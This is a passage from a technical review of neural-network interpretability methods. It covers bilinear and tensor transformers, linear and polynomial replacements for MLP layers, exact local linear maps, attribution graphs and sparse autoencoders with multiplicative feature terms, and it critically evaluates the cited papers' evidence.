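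In a third experiment, a network learned to add numbers modulo 113 (where the sum starts again from zero at 113). Earlier research had shown that networks solve this problem with waves of particular frequencies, which gave a known solution to check the measure against. Tensor similarity showed that the network kept reorganising after reaching perfect accuracy, and the frequencies settled only near the end of training.

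Random normal inputs look nothing like photographs or text, so a large difference in tensor similarity may reflect behavior on inputs that never occur. To test how much this matters, the researchers trained small networks to find the second largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. For eight of them, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of the outputs on the actual inputs. The correlation was only 0.61 for the ninth, where one of the four numbers was always −10 and a substantial share of the weights therefore had no effect on the answer. Language may be closer to this case, since most possible combinations of activations correspond to no text.

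The researchers also compared 101 snapshots of a small language model taken during training. The model had two attention layers, no MLPs and 2.9 million parameters, almost three quarters of which convert tokens to vectors and back. Tensor similarity showed several phases with sharp transitions between them, while the other measures separated only the earliest snapshots from the rest. The researchers did not establish what the model learned in each phase.

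### Attention without softmax

Because softmax isn't a polynomial, the language model in the last experiment used bilinear attention instead. For each pair of positions, it computes two scores with separate sets of weights and multiplies them to get the attention weight.

Suppose a token can attend to three positions, and the first set of scores is 1, 2 and 3. Softmax would turn these into proportions of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Bilinear attention instead multiplies them by a second set of scores. If those are 2, −1 and 1, the attention weights are 2, −2 and 3. These weights are harder to think of as shares of attention, because they can be negative and don't have to add up to one. They are easier to analyse in one respect, because each weight depends only on its own pair of positions, whereas under softmax raising one position's score lowers the proportions of all the others.

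The calculation also explains why bilinear attention has degree five. Each score multiplies two activations. The attention weight is the product of two scores, so it multiplies four activations, and it is then multiplied by a fifth from the attended position. Two such layers can reach degree 25.

In ordinary attention, the score that each head computes before softmax is also bilinear. Unlike in a bilinear layer, we can't symmetrise its weight matrix without losing information, because the two input vectors come from different positions. For example, a head might give a high score when a verb attends to an earlier noun, but not when a noun attends to an earlier verb. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) examines the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of these matrices in trained language models. By O'Desky's measure, the matrices cluster near those of rank one, which compare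 a single direction at one position with a single direction at the other. This is encouraging for reading attention weights, but O'Desky considers the link between the matrices and language processing poorly understood.

### What the replacements cost

A transformer with bilinear layers and bilinear attention is called a tensor transformer. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) tested how well such models perform by training four language models, each with about 500 million parameters, on web text. Each model used a different combination of SwiGLU or bilinear layers with softmax or bilinear attention. Riggs measured how much training each needed to reach the same prediction error.

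Switching from SwiGLU to bilinear layers made almost no difference. Bilinear attention performed slightly worse, and the tensor transformer needed about 4% more data than the standard model. This broadly agrees with an earlier finding by Pearce and colleagues, cited by Dooms and colleagues, that transformers with bilinear layers are about 6% less data-efficient.

Riggs's own estimate for bilinear attention is wider, from 15% worse to 10% better than softmax, because the comparison was uneven. Bilinear attention needs twice as many matrices to compute scores, so the bilinear models had about 10% more parameters. Softmax attention also ran much faster because it used specialised code for graphics processors, but Riggs assumed for the comparison that both kinds took the same time per step.

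Bilinear attention could be faster than softmax attention on long texts. Softmax requires comparing every pair of positions, so the number of operations grows with the square of the text's length. Without softmax, a model can multiply its matrices in a different order and avoid building the table of pairs. The number of operations then grows in proportion to the text's length, but with the cube of the size of each attention head. For heads of size 128, the new order takes fewer operations on texts longer than 128², or about 16,000 tokens (the post's figure of 1,600 is a slip). At a million tokens, it would take about 60 times fewer. However, bilinear attention can't produce as wide a range of attention patterns on long texts.

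Riggs has not measured how the gap changes as models grow. The tensor variants did much worse in his first experiments, which used models about the size of GPT-2 small (roughly 124 million parameters). He thinks this is more likely because the training code he used had settings tuned for softmax models of that size than because tensor variants improve with scale. Production models have tens to hundreds of billions of parameters, according to *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, so a 4% gap at 500 million parameters is weak evidence of how large the gap would be in them.

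The models Riggs trained also weren't tensor networks throughout, because they rescaled some of the vectors used to compute attention scores, a step that is not polynomial. So the exact methods would not apply to every part of the models whose performance he measured.

### Test beds and dependable narrow systems

Riggs thinks tensor transformers can be worth building even if they don't replace the leading models. In *Black boxes for low stakes, interpretable AI for high stakes* (2026), he argues that a black box is good enough where mistakes do little harm, as when a computer can check a mathematical proof. Banks, power grids and hospitals need more dependable systems, but these can be narrow and therefore small. Networks for medical imaging, for example, have about 10 to 150 million parameters. Riggs expects that a completely interpretable model would sell even if it were ten times less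 efficient.

He also hopes a working example would give regulators something to require. In 1987 the American College of Radiology introduced voluntary accreditation for mammogram quality. Only half of providers applied, and only half of those passed. Congress made accreditation compulsory in 1992.

One weakness of the comparison is that radiologists already knew how to take a good mammogram, but nobody yet knows how to make a tensor transformer completely interpretable. Medicine may also be a hard place to start, because its datasets are often small and χ-nets seem to do worse with limited data. An exact formula doesn't make a system dependable unless people can use it to predict failures. In the apartment experiments described earlier, people who could see a two-variable formula still missed an obvious error.

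In *If you're interpreting &lt;1B parameter models, you should use a tensor transformer*, Riggs makes the more modest proposal that researchers who already work on small models use tensor transformers as test beds. Bilinear layers are so similar to the SwiGLU layers in models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 that he expects findings about one to carry over to the other. He is less confident about attention, because bilinear attention spreads its weights over more positions than softmax does. His proposal seems a reasonable bet for someone studying MLPs, although an experiment on both kinds of layer would be better evidence than the similarity of their formulas.

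Riggs also lists as an advantage that scaling a direction in an early layer doesn't change its relative effects on later parts of the network. This is true for a stack of bilinear layers without biases, where doubling a layer's input multiplies all its outputs by four. It isn't true for a transformer with a residual stream, because the copy of the input that bypasses the layer only doubles, so its size relative to the layer's output changes.

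Despite these advantages, Riggs says in the post on small models that he can't yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, and so can't offer one as a safe alternative. He finds even toy tasks hard to reverse engineer, and he estimates that only four or five people work on such networks full time. In the post on high-stakes uses, he gives tensor networks a 40% chance of solving interpretability completely. He says the difficulty is that researchers don't yet know how to define a feature, a circuit or simplicity, although a tensor network would let them calculate almost any quantity they could define.

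This admission matters more than the 4%. People usually say neural networks are hard to understand because their nonlinearities block exact analysis. A tensor transformer is still hard to understand, even though its nonlinearities mostly don't block exact analysis.

### A definition of a simpler explanation

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose one of the missing definitions in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They require an explanation to be faithful, meaning that someone could use it to reconstruct each part of the network to within a chosen tolerance. Among faithful explanations, they prefer the shortest.

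The length has two components. One is the number of bits needed to describe the network's parts and how they connect, and the other is the number needed to explain to a person what the parts mean. Rearranging a network into different parts, without changing what it computes, can reduce the first and increase the second. It improves the explanation only if

bits saved in describing the network ≥ extra bits needed to explain its parts

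If a rearrangement shortens the network's description by 1,000 bits but the new parts take 1,500 more bits to explain, the explanation has become worse, even though the network looks simpler. Removing 70% of a χ-net's dimensions clearly shortens the description. Whether it also helps a person depends on how much explanation the new parts need, which varies with what the person already knows and is much harder to measure.

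Gauderis and colleagues suggest measuring description length in a way that favours forms people expect to understand, such as those with few connections or few dimensions. If those expectations are correct, shorter descriptions count as better explanations. They also conjecture that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system, which they call explanatory optimism. The practical value of compression depends on this conjecture, although their theorems do not. The paper has no experiments and leaves the use of tensor networks to future work.

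Depth also makes the tolerance harder to choose, because small errors in the parts can grow. Suppose an explanation makes the output of every bilinear layer 1% too large. The second layer multiplies two inputs that are each 1% too large and adds its own 1% error, so its output is about 3% too large. After three layers the error is about 7%, and after ten the output is about 26,000 times too large. Normalisation would remove an error that scales all activations equally, but not one that changes their direction.

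Some researchers also look for short descriptions of ordinary language models. Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* describes a way to split a trained model's weights into simpler subcomponents and study how these interact to produce an output. The method doesn't require a special architecture, but it traces the interactions on particular inputs, so it doesn't try to cover every possible input from the weights alone.

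## Can the layers of an ordinary language model be replaced by linear or quadratic maps?

As the first section explained, no table of coefficients describes an ordinary language model exactly, but researchers can still describe one partially with simple formulas. They can find a linear or quadratic formula that approximates a layer on all the inputs it is likely to receive, or a linear formula that matches the whole network exactly but only on one input.

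A single ReLU neuron, which outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, shows the difference between approximating a function across many inputs and describing it exactly on one. If x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best straight line is 0.4 + 0.5x, which explains 73% of the variance in the output. The best quadratic is 0.2 + 0.5x + 0.2x², which explains 97%. Both work for typical inputs but fail for unusual ones. At x = −5, the quadratic gives 2.7 and the neuron gives 0. On any one input, the neuron exactly multiplies x by a constant, but the constant depends on the input. It is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = −1.

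### Calculating the best fit from the weights

The usual way to fit a formula to a layer is to run the network on many inputs and do a regression. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, instead calculate the fit from the layer's weights and an assumption about its inputs. In the simplest case, they assume that the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance. For an MLP of the form W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, the linear fit takes four steps:

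1. Find the distribution of each neuron's input, y. It is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is also normal, and its mean and variance follow from the weights.
2. Find the covariance of the neuron's output with each of the layer's inputs. For normal variables, a result called Stein's lemma gives Cov(σ(y), xⱼ) = Cov(y, xⱼ) × (average slope of σ).
3. Calculate the average slope. For ReLU the slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the average is the share of inputs that turn the neuron on.
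4. Put these covariances into the least-squares formula. The covariance of the inputs cancels, which leaves the coefficients W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix of the average slopes.

The best linear fit therefore keeps the layer's weights and scales each neuron by the fraction of the time it is on. The neuron in the example above is on half the time, so its slope is 0.5.

For the quadratic fit, Belrose and Rigg treat every product xᵢxⱼ as another column in the regression. This requires the average product of a neuron's output and two inputs. They split each input into a part that y predicts and a leftover, which is independent of y if the inputs and y are jointly normal. This reduces an average over many variables to averages over one. The method also works for gated units. It produces an interaction matrix for each output, which researchers can decompose into eigenvectors as they do for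 a bilinear layer.

The calculation soon becomes too large. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore 307,720 squares and products, whose covariance matrix has about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg couldn't solve this directly, so they calculated the answer for uncorrelated inputs and then improved it by training on samples. They regard degree two as the practical limit, and say that their approach alone can do little for an MLP that a quadratic fits badly.

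The paper's abstract reports that quadratic fits explain over 95% of the variance in network outputs. That figure is for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST and tested on artificial samples drawn from normal distributions that match the ten digit classes, rather than on real images. The linear fit's results appear only in a plot. The share of variance it left unexplained rose sharply between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, while the quadratic fit's stayed nearly constant, which suggests that the network was learning mostly quadratic features during that period. The experiments did not include a language model.

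Belrose and Rigg also ran an experiment that is more convincing than the R-squared. They took the ten input directions that the linear fit uses and removed them from every test image. Removing four brought the original network's accuracy below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to chance, although people could still read the digits. So the linear fit had identified directions that the network depends on.

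### Putting linear maps into language models

For a language model, a more direct test is to swap the linear map into the model and measure how well it still predicts text, usually by perplexity. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, tested linear replacements for the MLPs in six models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. For each MLP, Balogh recorded the inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, fitted a linear map to them by ridge regression, and replaced the MLP with that map, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

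| Model | Parameters | MLPs tested | Smallest rise in perplexity | Largest rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 23 of 24 | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 36 of 36 | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 162 million | 5 of 12 | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 405 million | 6 of 24 | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0 billion | 6 of 16 | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 32 of 32 | 1.9% | 513.2% |

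Any single MLP in GPT-2 Large can therefore be replaced by a linear map with little loss in performance, but replacing the first MLP ruins Pythia-2.8B. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers that can be replaced with a loss of less than 4%. The table doesn't support this for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, although Balogh tested only a few of their layers.

The linear map also does much worse on a few tokens than the averages suggest. In a middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, it raised the prediction loss by only 0.003 for the median token, but by 0.45 at the 95th percentile. Balogh trained a simple classifier to choose between the linear map and the MLP for each token. In GPT-2 Medium, it chose the linear map about 40% of the time, with almost no increase in loss. But it was only slightly better than chance at identifying individual tokens that needed the MLP. A list of words that needed the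 MLP in one set of Wikipedia articles was almost useless for predicting which words needed it in another set, with a correlation of 0.04. So there is no simple rule for when to trust the linear description.

Balogh also replaced several MLPs of GPT-2 Medium one after another, and briefly retrained the rest of the model after each replacement. With five linear maps, perplexity was the same as at the start, and with twelve it was 72% higher. Both the retraining and the test used Wikipedia text, which favours the altered model. After longer retraining, a model with four linear maps had 13.5% lower perplexity than the original, but a control model with no replacements improved by 14.8%. A version that could mix each linear map with the original MLP improved by 17.3%. These results show that some of the nonlinearity is dispensable, but they do not establish Balogh's conclusion that the four original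 MLPs were actively harmful.

### Fitting polynomials to what is left over

If an MLP is mostly linear, the remainder might be a simple interaction. Balogh (2026) looked for one in GPT-2 Small in a second paper, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*. He subtracted the best linear fit from each MLP's output and tried to predict the remainder with polynomials of degree two to seven. To keep the polynomials manageable, he first reduced the MLP's 768 inputs to the 50 directions along which they vary most. He tested the polynomials on new tokens from the 10% for which the linear fit was worst.

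The polynomials mostly failed to explain the remainder. They accounted for at most 6% of its variance in the tenth layer and at most 26% in the twelfth and last layer. Sorting the tokens into groups and fitting a separate polynomial to each group didn't help in the tenth layer. The exception was the paragraph break, for which a cubic explained 45% of the remainder in the last layer.

The experiment's design may have made the polynomials look worse than they are. A full polynomial of degree four in 50 variables has 316,251 terms, far too many to determine from the 100,000 tokens used. Lack of data can't fully explain the poor results, because a cubic in ten directions, with at most 286 terms, did about as badly in the tenth layer. But the polynomials used only the directions with the most variance, which may leave out directions that matter.

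Balogh's explanation is that the MLP works like a set of switches, which smooth polynomials imitate poorly. In the last layer, one neuron was on for 95% of the tokens where seven other neurons were all off, and for 0.5% of the tokens where all seven were on. Removing the whole MLP raised perplexity by 43% on the first group of tokens and 10% on the second. Balogh didn't find the pattern in two larger GPT-2 models, but checked neurons with the same index numbers, which have no connection to the neurons in the small model.

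The two papers are compatible. The first shows that a linear map is good enough for most tokens in many layers, and the second shows that the remaining error is not a simple polynomial. However, they have the same author and both rely heavily on GPT-2.

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, separately fitted linear maps to all 36 MLPs of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and a Llama-style model of similar size. R-squared ranged from 0.22 to 0.996, with very different values in neighbouring layers. Adding a quadratic term of rank 16 raised R-squared by a median of less than 0.01 and by at most 0.13. The gain was no larger where the linear fit was worse. Rank 16 is very restrictive for an MLP with about 3,000 neurons, so a full quadratic might do better. Still, both researchers found that low-degree products recover little of what the linear fit misses.

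This is consistent with the last section, in which models with bilinear layers performed almost as well as ordinary ones, because a model trained with bilinear layers can learn a computation that suits them. A quadratic fit to a finished model has to approximate a computation that was learned with a different nonlinearity.

### Why a close fit can still ruin the model

Whipp also measured how much perplexity rose when a linear map replaced each MLP. The results below show how poorly R-squared predicts the damage.

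| MLP replaced | R-squared of linear fit | Rise in perplexity (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-style model, first | 0.96 | 76 |
| Llama-style model, fourth | 0.98 | 40 |
| Pythia-160M, first | 0.92 | 52 |
| GPT-2 Small, first | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 Small, second | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 Small, eleventh | 0.67 | 5.5 |

Replacing the first MLP with a linear map that explained 96% of its variance nearly tripled the Llama-style model's perplexity, which started at about 41.

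One reason is that R-squared gives more weight to outputs that vary more. Suppose a layer has two outputs, with variances of 99 and 1. A fit that reproduces the first perfectly but explains none of the variance in the second has an R-squared of 0.99. If later layers depend on the second output, the model still fails. The variance in real layers can be almost this uneven. In the third MLP of GPT-2 Small, almost all the variance lay in a single direction, and Whipp's linear fit had an overall R-squared of 0.996 even though the median output had an R-squared of only 0.16.

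A small amount of variance can have a large effect on perplexity. When Whipp added the quadratic term to the fit for the first MLP of the Llama-style model, R-squared rose by only 0.002, but replacing the MLP with the fit then raised perplexity by 43 points instead of 76.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, tested this more directly by keeping only the highest-variance directions of the residual stream in GPT-2's middle layers. Eight of the 768 directions held about 95% of the variance, but keeping only those raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions, which held about 99.9% of the variance, still gave a perplexity of 145. These results are also why Balogh's choice of 50 high-variance directions is a concern.

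Another reason is that a fit depends on the inputs used to make it. The slope of the best line through x² changes with the range of x, as an earlier section showed, and the same is true of a linear map fitted to an MLP. Once an earlier layer is altered, later layers receive inputs unlike those in the fitting data. Salfati replaced the whole last block of Mistral 7B, including its attention, with a linear map that had 6.3 million parameters instead of 218 million, and perplexity rose by only 1.7 points. But replacing five blocks in sequence lowered the R-squared of the fits from 0.94 to 0.60 and raised perplexity by 151 points, because each replacement added its own error and changed the inputs to the next.

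Even with accurate replacements for every layer, combining them into one readable formula would be difficult. In unpublished work, Redwood Research tried to expand ordinary networks into polynomial terms, but the attempt failed because there were too many terms. Suppose each layer passes its input on and adds a quadratic function of it. If the input to a layer is a sum of T terms, the output has T + T² terms, because the quadratic function pairs every term with every other and with itself. Starting from one term, the first five layers produce totals of 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The sixth brings the total to about 10 trillion, even when each vector is counted as a single term rather than split into separate inputs. Most of the terms may be negligible, but a researcher needs some way to tell which ones without calculating them all.

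### Exact linear maps for a single input

A description of one input avoids the approximation. The method is to run the model on a prompt, record certain numbers, and treat them as constants. Three parts of a transformer need this treatment:

- In attention, the softmax proportions become constants, so each update is a sum with fixed weights.
- In normalisation, the number that divides each vector becomes a constant, so the step only rescales the vector.
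- In a gated unit, the half of the product that passes through the nonlinearity becomes a constant, so the unit multiplies the other half by fixed numbers.

Every step is now linear (or linear plus a constant), so the whole network is too. Its output on the recorded prompt hasn't changed.

The product y = x₁x₂ illustrates this kind of description and its limits. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the output is 6. Freezing x₁ gives y = 3x₂, which is exact at this point. If x₁ then rises to 4, the true output is 8, but the frozen formula still gives 6. Freezing x₂ instead gives y = 2x₁, which is also exact at this point but attributes the whole output to x₁ rather than x₂. The coefficients therefore depend on which part the researcher freezes. The ordinary slopes, 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, predict the effect of small changes, but multiplying each slope by its input and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 ×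 2 = 12, not the output of 6.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applied the method to models from six families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. The method produces one matrix for each token in the prompt. Multiplying each token's starting vector by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the vector from which the model predicts the next token. At standard numerical precision, the relative error was about one in a million.

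The algebra guarantees this accuracy, so it isn't evidence that the matrices explain the model. The matrices are also hard to read. For Llama 3.2 3B, each has about 9.4 million entries, so a prompt of eight tokens produces about 75 million. Golden therefore used singular value decomposition, the counterpart of eigenvectors for matrices that aren't symmetric, to split each matrix into pairs of input and output directions. A few pairs accounted for most of each matrix, and many of the strongest output directions corresponded to plausible words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", these included "bridge", "highway" and "Golden", as in the Golden Gate Bridge, which leads south out of Marin County. Directions in the early layers were unintelligible.

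Golden acknowledges that the matrices will be extremely different a short distance from the original input, but argues that this matters less for language models, whose inputs are always whole tokens. It still matters a lot for interpretation, because replacing a token moves the input a long way. To find out what the model would have done with "tunnel" instead of "bridge", a researcher has to run the model again and calculate new matrices. The old matrices describe only the calculation for "bridge", much as 1 × x describes the ReLU neuron at x = 2.

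Some of the information carries over to other prompts. In a pilot experiment, Golden took the matrices from a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and mixed their output into the same layer while the model processed other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden reports only one example for each of three models.

### Attribution graphs

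Golden's matrices connect the prompt directly to the prediction without showing the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from Anthropic, uses similar freezing to calculate weights between features inside the model. It freezes attention and normalisation, and replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using only a few active features at a time. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

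With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and error terms. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activity of s on this prompt and wₛₜ is the total weight of all the linear routes from s to t. It has the same form as a coefficient times an input in a regression. The sum is exact until it reaches the feature's own threshold, below which the feature stays off. Drawing the contributions as arrows gives an attribution graph.

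For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features that promote the first letter of each word, which feed into a feature that promotes "DAG". The researchers also tested the graphs by changing the activity of a feature and checking whether other features and the output responded as expected from the arrows. The responses generally went in the right direction, with some deviations.

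*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), by other researchers, extends the approach to Gemma-3-4b-it, which processes both images and text. The paper uses a separate transcoder for each layer.

### How much the graphs leave unexplained

The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLPs perfectly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with the transcoder, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for a transcoder trained on GPT-2 Small.

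To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing part of each MLP's output as an error term. The outputs then match exactly, but the errors have no incoming arrows, so the graph doesn't explain where they come from. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, each error term is specific to one input, so the corrected model matches the original only on that input.

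Two scores, both described in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), measure how much of a graph depends on these errors. Completeness is the share of the input to each node that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with more weight on nodes that affect the prediction more. The replacement score is the share of paths from the prompt to the prediction that pass only through features. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training transcoders, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. So errors supply about 5% of the direct input but affect about 20% of the paths. The second share is larger because a path has several steps. For example, if 95% of the input at each of four steps came from features, about 81% of the total would avoid errors.

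The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so people usually see a smaller version. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The smaller graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so they group similar features by hand.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that the features work as the original model does. Goodfire chose a task whose mechanism was already partly known. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small favours two-digit endings above 11. Earlier research had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it, whatever the starting year is. Some of the transcoder's features instead promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, so they could support 62 as an answer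 even when the war began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years between 1706 and 1714. Many such features together might produce the right behaviour, but in a different way from the neurons. Goodfire examined features chosen from a single prompt, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to interpret the weights between features without reference to a prompt, which would be more like reading regression coefficients. They managed this for the addition of small numbers. But the weights were often harder to interpret than the graphs, because many reflect interference between features rather than a meaningful connection.

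These scores don't cover attention, which the method holds fixed. The graphs show what information moved from one token to another, but not why it moved. In the acronym example, the word "National" had little influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. Attention scores are products, so freezing them leaves out some of the clearest cases of multiplication in the model.

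## Do the features inside a language model combine by multiplication?

Attribution graphs add up the contributions of separate features. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find features in the first place, also rely on addition. An autoencoder converts an activation vector x into feature strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

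where b is a constant vector and each d is the direction of one feature. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is one of many papers that use this formula. It has the form of a regression with main effects and no interactions. A feature of a given strength always adds the same vector, whatever other features are active.

### What a sum of features can miss

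Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, argue that meanings don't always combine by addition. Their main example is "Starbucks". A text can mention a star and coffee without referring to the company, so a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature can't represent the brand just by being active together.

Suppose the star direction is (1, 0, 0), the coffee direction is (0, 1, 0), and the activation for "Starbucks" is (1, 1, 1). With both features at strength 1, the sum is (1, 1, 0), which lacks the third entry. A product term supplies it:

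x ≈ z₁(1, 0, 0) + z₂(0, 1, 0) + z₁z₂(0, 0, 1)

An ordinary autoencoder can also supply it by giving Starbucks its own feature with direction (0, 0, 1). This makes the reconstruction perfect, but nothing in the dictionary connects the new feature to stars or coffee. The additive assumption therefore limits what we can learn from a dictionary more than what the dictionary can reconstruct.

### PolySAE

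PolySAE finds feature strengths the same way as an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but adds products of two and three features to the reconstruction. It can't give every product its own direction because there are too many products. The 16,384 features in the experiments form 134 million pairs, and each direction in GPT-2 Small has 768 entries, so the pairs alone would need about 100 billion numbers.

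Instead, PolySAE uses a low-rank formula, much like the one in SPAM. Each feature gets a list of 64 or 128 numbers for its interactions, depending on the language model. The pairs then take three steps:

1. For each position in the lists, multiply every active feature's number by the feature's strength and add up the results.
2. Square each total.
3. Multiply each squared total by a learned direction, and add the results to the reconstruction.

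If the numbers at one position are 0.6 for star and 0.5 for coffee, the squared total is

(0.6z₁ + 0.5z₂)² = 0.36z₁² + 0.6z₁z₂ + 0.25z₂²

Squaring the sum of two features gives their product along with the square of each, and other positions may cancel those squares. Cubing the sums gives products of three features. For GPT-2 Small, these additions make the autoencoder only about 3% larger.

Koromilas and colleagues trained three types of sparse autoencoder, each with and without products, on one layer from each of four language models. To test whether the features matched recognisable concepts, they used six text-classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news article. For each label, they picked one feature and predicted the label from that feature's strength alone. The table shows F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the six tasks and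 three autoencoder types.

| Language model | Without products | With products | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 |

The average gain of about 8 points is large, but it is only indirect evidence of multiplication. The test used the strengths of single features and ignored the product terms, so it shows that training with products changes which features an autoencoder learns. The gain shrinks to about 5.5 points when the classifier can use five features instead of one. The gain is also smallest for Gemma, the only one of the four models whose MLPs multiply activations in gated units. This weakens the case that PolySAE benefits from products the network computes, although Gemma also differs from the others in size and training.

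PolySAE didn't reconstruct the activations any better than the ordinary autoencoder. Its error was higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and the same in two. PolySAE can match an ordinary autoencoder by setting the weights on its products to zero, so its error should have fallen if the activations contained many products that the ordinary autoencoder missed. Perhaps the ordinary autoencoder already covered most of the products with dedicated features.

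### Do the interaction weights capture composition?

Koromilas and colleagues also asked whether the products reflect meaning or only how often features appear together. They ran GPT-2 Small on a million web texts and counted how often each pair of features was active on the same token. The size of a pair's interaction weights correlated with this count at only 0.06. In the ordinary autoencoder, the covariance between the strengths of two features correlated with the count at 0.82. They conclude that the products capture composition largely independently of how often features appear together.

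The two correlations are not comparable. Covariance is calculated from the activations, so it tends to be larger, almost by definition, for features that are often active together. The interaction weights come from the decoder, and there is no reason to expect a regression coefficient to depend on how often its variable occurs. In the farmer's table, the interaction between water and fertiliser is 5 whether half the fields get both treatments or only a tenth do. The correlation of 0.06 rules out PolySAE merely storing the counts, but it doesn't show that the weights capture composition, because random weights would also have a correlation near zero.

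The researchers highlight pairs of features that have strong weights but rarely occur together. The training data provide the least information about these pairs. The low-rank formula assigns weights even to pairs that never occur together, so some of the strong weights may be as meaningless as those on the edge pixels of the digit classifiers.

The content of the pairs is better evidence. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the words that most activated each feature in a pair, along with passages where both were active, and asked it to score how well the interaction matched the compound concept. It scored 12% of the 70,000 pairs it judged above 0.9. Examples include "genetic" with "mod" in "genetically-modified", and "administration" with the ending "-ers" in "administrators". But two features active on the same word will often suggest a compound whether or not the autoencoder multiplies them.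 Running the same test on pairs with weak weights would show how much of the 12% is due to the interactions.

In the last experiment, the researchers took 27 compound concepts from PolySAE's own examples and tried to steer GPT-2 Small towards each one by adding feature directions to its activations. With the features for Canada and oil, PolySAE's directions led the model to complete a sentence about a cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL", while the ordinary autoencoder's led to "Trans Mountain pipeline". PolySAE made the target word more likely than the ordinary autoencoder did for 21 of the 27 concepts. However, the researchers added only the two features' separate directions, d₁ + d₂, and left out the direction for their product. The experiment therefore shows that PolySAE learned useful directions for single features, and that adding two of them can be enough to evoke a compound concept.

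### Features that are quadratic functions

PolySAE represents each feature as a direction and multiplies features in the decoder, whereas a bilinear autoencoder makes each feature a quadratic function of the activation and adds the features together. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) describes one built from a bilinear layer, with an optional matrix that mixes the resulting features. The autoencoder then uses the same weights in reverse to reconstruct the products xᵢxⱼ of the activation's entries instead of the activation itself.

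If the activations for some concept lie on a circle around the origin, x₁² + x₂² has the same value at every point on it, so a bilinear autoencoder can describe the whole circle with a single quadratic feature. An ordinary autoencoder would need several features, each covering one arc. However, a bilinear autoencoder, like a bilinear layer without biases, can't distinguish x from −x.

An activation with 1,024 entries has more than a million pairwise products. Training uses the same dot-product shortcut as the comparison of deep networks, so these products don't have to be written out.

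Dooms and Gauderis trained their autoencoders on one layer of Qwen3-0.6B. They combined features that worked closely together, found the three most important eigenvectors of each combination, and plotted activations along them. The first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, and uses of "new" formed a triangle. Dooms and Gauderis chose these examples from about 50 candidates. Most concepts were mainly linear, but about half of the plots also had some nonlinear structure. Because the plots are linear projections of real activations, the shapes must be present in the model. The meaning of the shapes is less certain, since one plot of an unselected feature combined words like "global" with words like "believe".

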